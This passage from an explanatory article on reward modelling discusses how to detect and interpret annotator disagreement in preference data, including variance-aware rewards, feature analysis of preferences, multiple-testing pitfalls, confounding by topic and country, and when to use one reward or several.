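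These detectors are too weak to classify individual pairs reliably, but they can help a developer decide which prompts to show to more people. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in a popular benchmark that their rating-based detector scored as most divisive. Of these, 21 raised the question of whether to comply or refuse, and eight were too vague to have one clear answer.

### Why choices alone can't fix the spread

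Preference choices alone also can't determine the scale of a bell-curve reward. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, the gap between the means must be about a quarter of the combined standard deviation. A gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits that result as well as a gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

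Applying one multiplier to the whole dataset would not change r². But developers usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt could have a different multiplier, and the choices alone can't establish whether people are more divided over one prompt than another.

The solution that Fang and colleagues propose is to record whether each response passes a low and a high standard, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ gives the shares of people who say yes, and the standards are placed at 0 and 1 on the reward scale, then

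σ = 1 / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = σz₁.

| | Say acceptable | Say excellent | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 84% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The two responses have the same average reward, but B is much more divisive. Fang and colleagues prove that two standards are enough to determine both quantities, but their experiments used labels from existing reward models and AI judges. Such labels can set the scale, but they can't replace people's opinions about whether a response is acceptable. A developer who wants to study group differences should ask annotators these questions. Their answers would also show whether an order reversal is serious.

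### Find out what people disagree about

Detecting that people disagree about a pair of responses doesn't explain why they disagree. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for features of responses that influence people's choices, without specifying them in advance. The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using a few of 32 features. A language model uses examples to write a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis".

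A developer can check how a dataset's responses differ before anyone has chosen between them, to see what the data could reveal. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether they refuse. Community Alignment's responses differ in content and values but have a fairly consistent style, so choices between them may reveal little about whether women and men want different tones.

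The researchers then used a hierarchical model with an adjustment for each annotator to estimate how much each feature's effect varies between annotators in Community Alignment. The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. People's preferences on this feature had a standard deviation of 0.42, almost twice that of the next feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

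Developers can use this evidence to identify a specific disagreement that a pooled reward would settle in favour of the majority. The evidence is also fairly robust. When the researchers split the annotators into two random halves, largely the same features were most divisive in each half.

The descriptions need checking against examples. Emphasising environmental sustainability made a response 34 percentage points less likely to win. In the examples Movva and colleagues inspected, people had asked for things like outfits for a formal event, and the sustainability advice wasn't relevant, so the result doesn't mean that annotators opposed environmental protection. The features also miss some of what matters to people, since they improve on guessing by only about two thirds as much as a trained reward model does.

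### When many tests find something by chance

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the effect of each feature differed by age, country, education, gender and politics. They found gender differences for two features: paragraphs and lists (p = 0.000005), and prioritising well-being, mindfulness and relaxation (p = 0.0004).

Testing 31 features at the 5 per cent level would produce one or two significant results by chance, so the researchers multiplied each p-value by the number of features (the Bonferroni correction). But they tested the features for five traits, which makes 155 tests. Correcting for all 155 lowers the threshold to about 0.0003, and the uncorrected p-value for well-being is slightly above that.

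The result for paragraphs and lists has a different weakness because the models behind the gender tests don't adjust for individual annotators. They treat each person's choices as independent of one another, which matters most for features on which individuals differ most. With about 65 comparisons per person and a standard deviation of 0.42 in people's preferences, the true variance of the gender gap would be roughly four times what the test assumes. The p-value would rise to between 0.02 and 0.05, which isn't significant after correction for 31 features. It is therefore well established that individuals differ over lists, but not that women and men do.

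A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing one or two features to test before looking at the data. To explore many features, the developer can look for differences in half of the people and test only the most promising ones in the other half. The developer can also run a permutation test, recording the largest gap across all features and traits in each shuffle, then checking whether the real gaps exceed nearly all of the recorded ones.

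### Topic and country

A gender gap can also arise because women and men asked about different things. Suppose everyone, regardless of gender, prefers the friendly version for 65 per cent of personal questions and 35 per cent of technical ones. If 70 per cent of women's questions and 50 per cent of men's are personal, then women choose the friendly version

0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 35 = 56 per cent of the time,

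and men choose it 50 per cent of the time. These are exactly the figures from the earlier example, but here women and men agree completely about each kind of question. One reward can therefore serve both.

If the two groups can't judge the same prompts and responses, the developer can compare women and men within each topic and shuffle labels only among people who judged the same topics. The unadjusted gap is still useful for showing which group is more affected by poor answers. In this example, if the chatbot answers personal questions poorly, women will be affected more, but the remedy is better training on those questions, not a separate reward for women.

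Differences between countries can also look like gender differences when the share of women varies by country. The gender gap may also differ between countries, as Falk and Hermle found for economic preferences, so a model needs to let the effect of gender vary by country. That requires many people from each country.

Merging datasets creates similar problems. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely to win in Anthropic's HH data. If a developer merged two such datasets, one with mostly men and the other with mostly women, they could mistake the difference between the settings for a difference between women and men.

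### Choose one reward or several

The table shows what the main patterns of results suggest. "Context" means information the reward model receives besides the prompt and response.

| Pattern | Suggested design |
|---|---|
| People contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other | One reward, with clearer questions and more data |
| Groups differ in how strongly they prefer a response, but not in which one | One reward, with results checked by group |
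| Preferences depend on the topic, language or country | One reward, with that information as context |
| Individuals differ in stable ways, but groups hardly do | One reward, with the person's own preferences as context |
| Groups often prefer opposite responses, and group rewards predict new people's choices better | Several rewards, or one with the group as context |

Before seeing the results, a developer should decide how large a difference between groups would justify a more complicated design. Otherwise, they could treat a trivial gap as important because the sample is very large, or miss a serious conflict because it is small.

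A single reward can also account for disagreement without any context. *Distributional Preference Learning* scored each response near the bottom of its range instead of at the average, which penalises responses that some judgements rate very low. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, this cut the rate at which one version of the model preferred a harmful response to a safe one from 32 to 13 per cent, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66 per cent. The disagreement in that test was between two goals, so it is uncertain how well the method would protect a group of people with unusual preferences.

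To account for individual differences, a reward model can take a few of a person's earlier choices as context. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a single model that infers a new person's reward from such examples, without retraining. Movva and colleagues adapted only to each person's preference for paragraphs or lists. With 16 of a person's conversations, this raised a measure of prediction quality on other conversations by 1.1 per cent. The gain is small, but this kind of adaptation carries little risk, whereas adapting to someone's political views could trap them in an echo chamber.

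Separate rewards are the most demanding option. The developer must decide which reward applies to each user, and someone who disagrees with most of their group may be worse off than under a shared reward. Separate models also take more computation to train and run, and Shashidhar and colleagues leave open whether the gain in accuracy is worth it.

In the friendly-or-terse example, the results don't justify separate rewards for women and men. A reward for women would score the friendly version higher, though women reject it 44 per cent of the time, and a reward for men would score both versions equally. If repeated questions showed that the same people keep choosing terse answers, the developer could let users set the tone. This would help women and men who prefer terse answers equally, and the developer wouldn't need to know anyone's gender.
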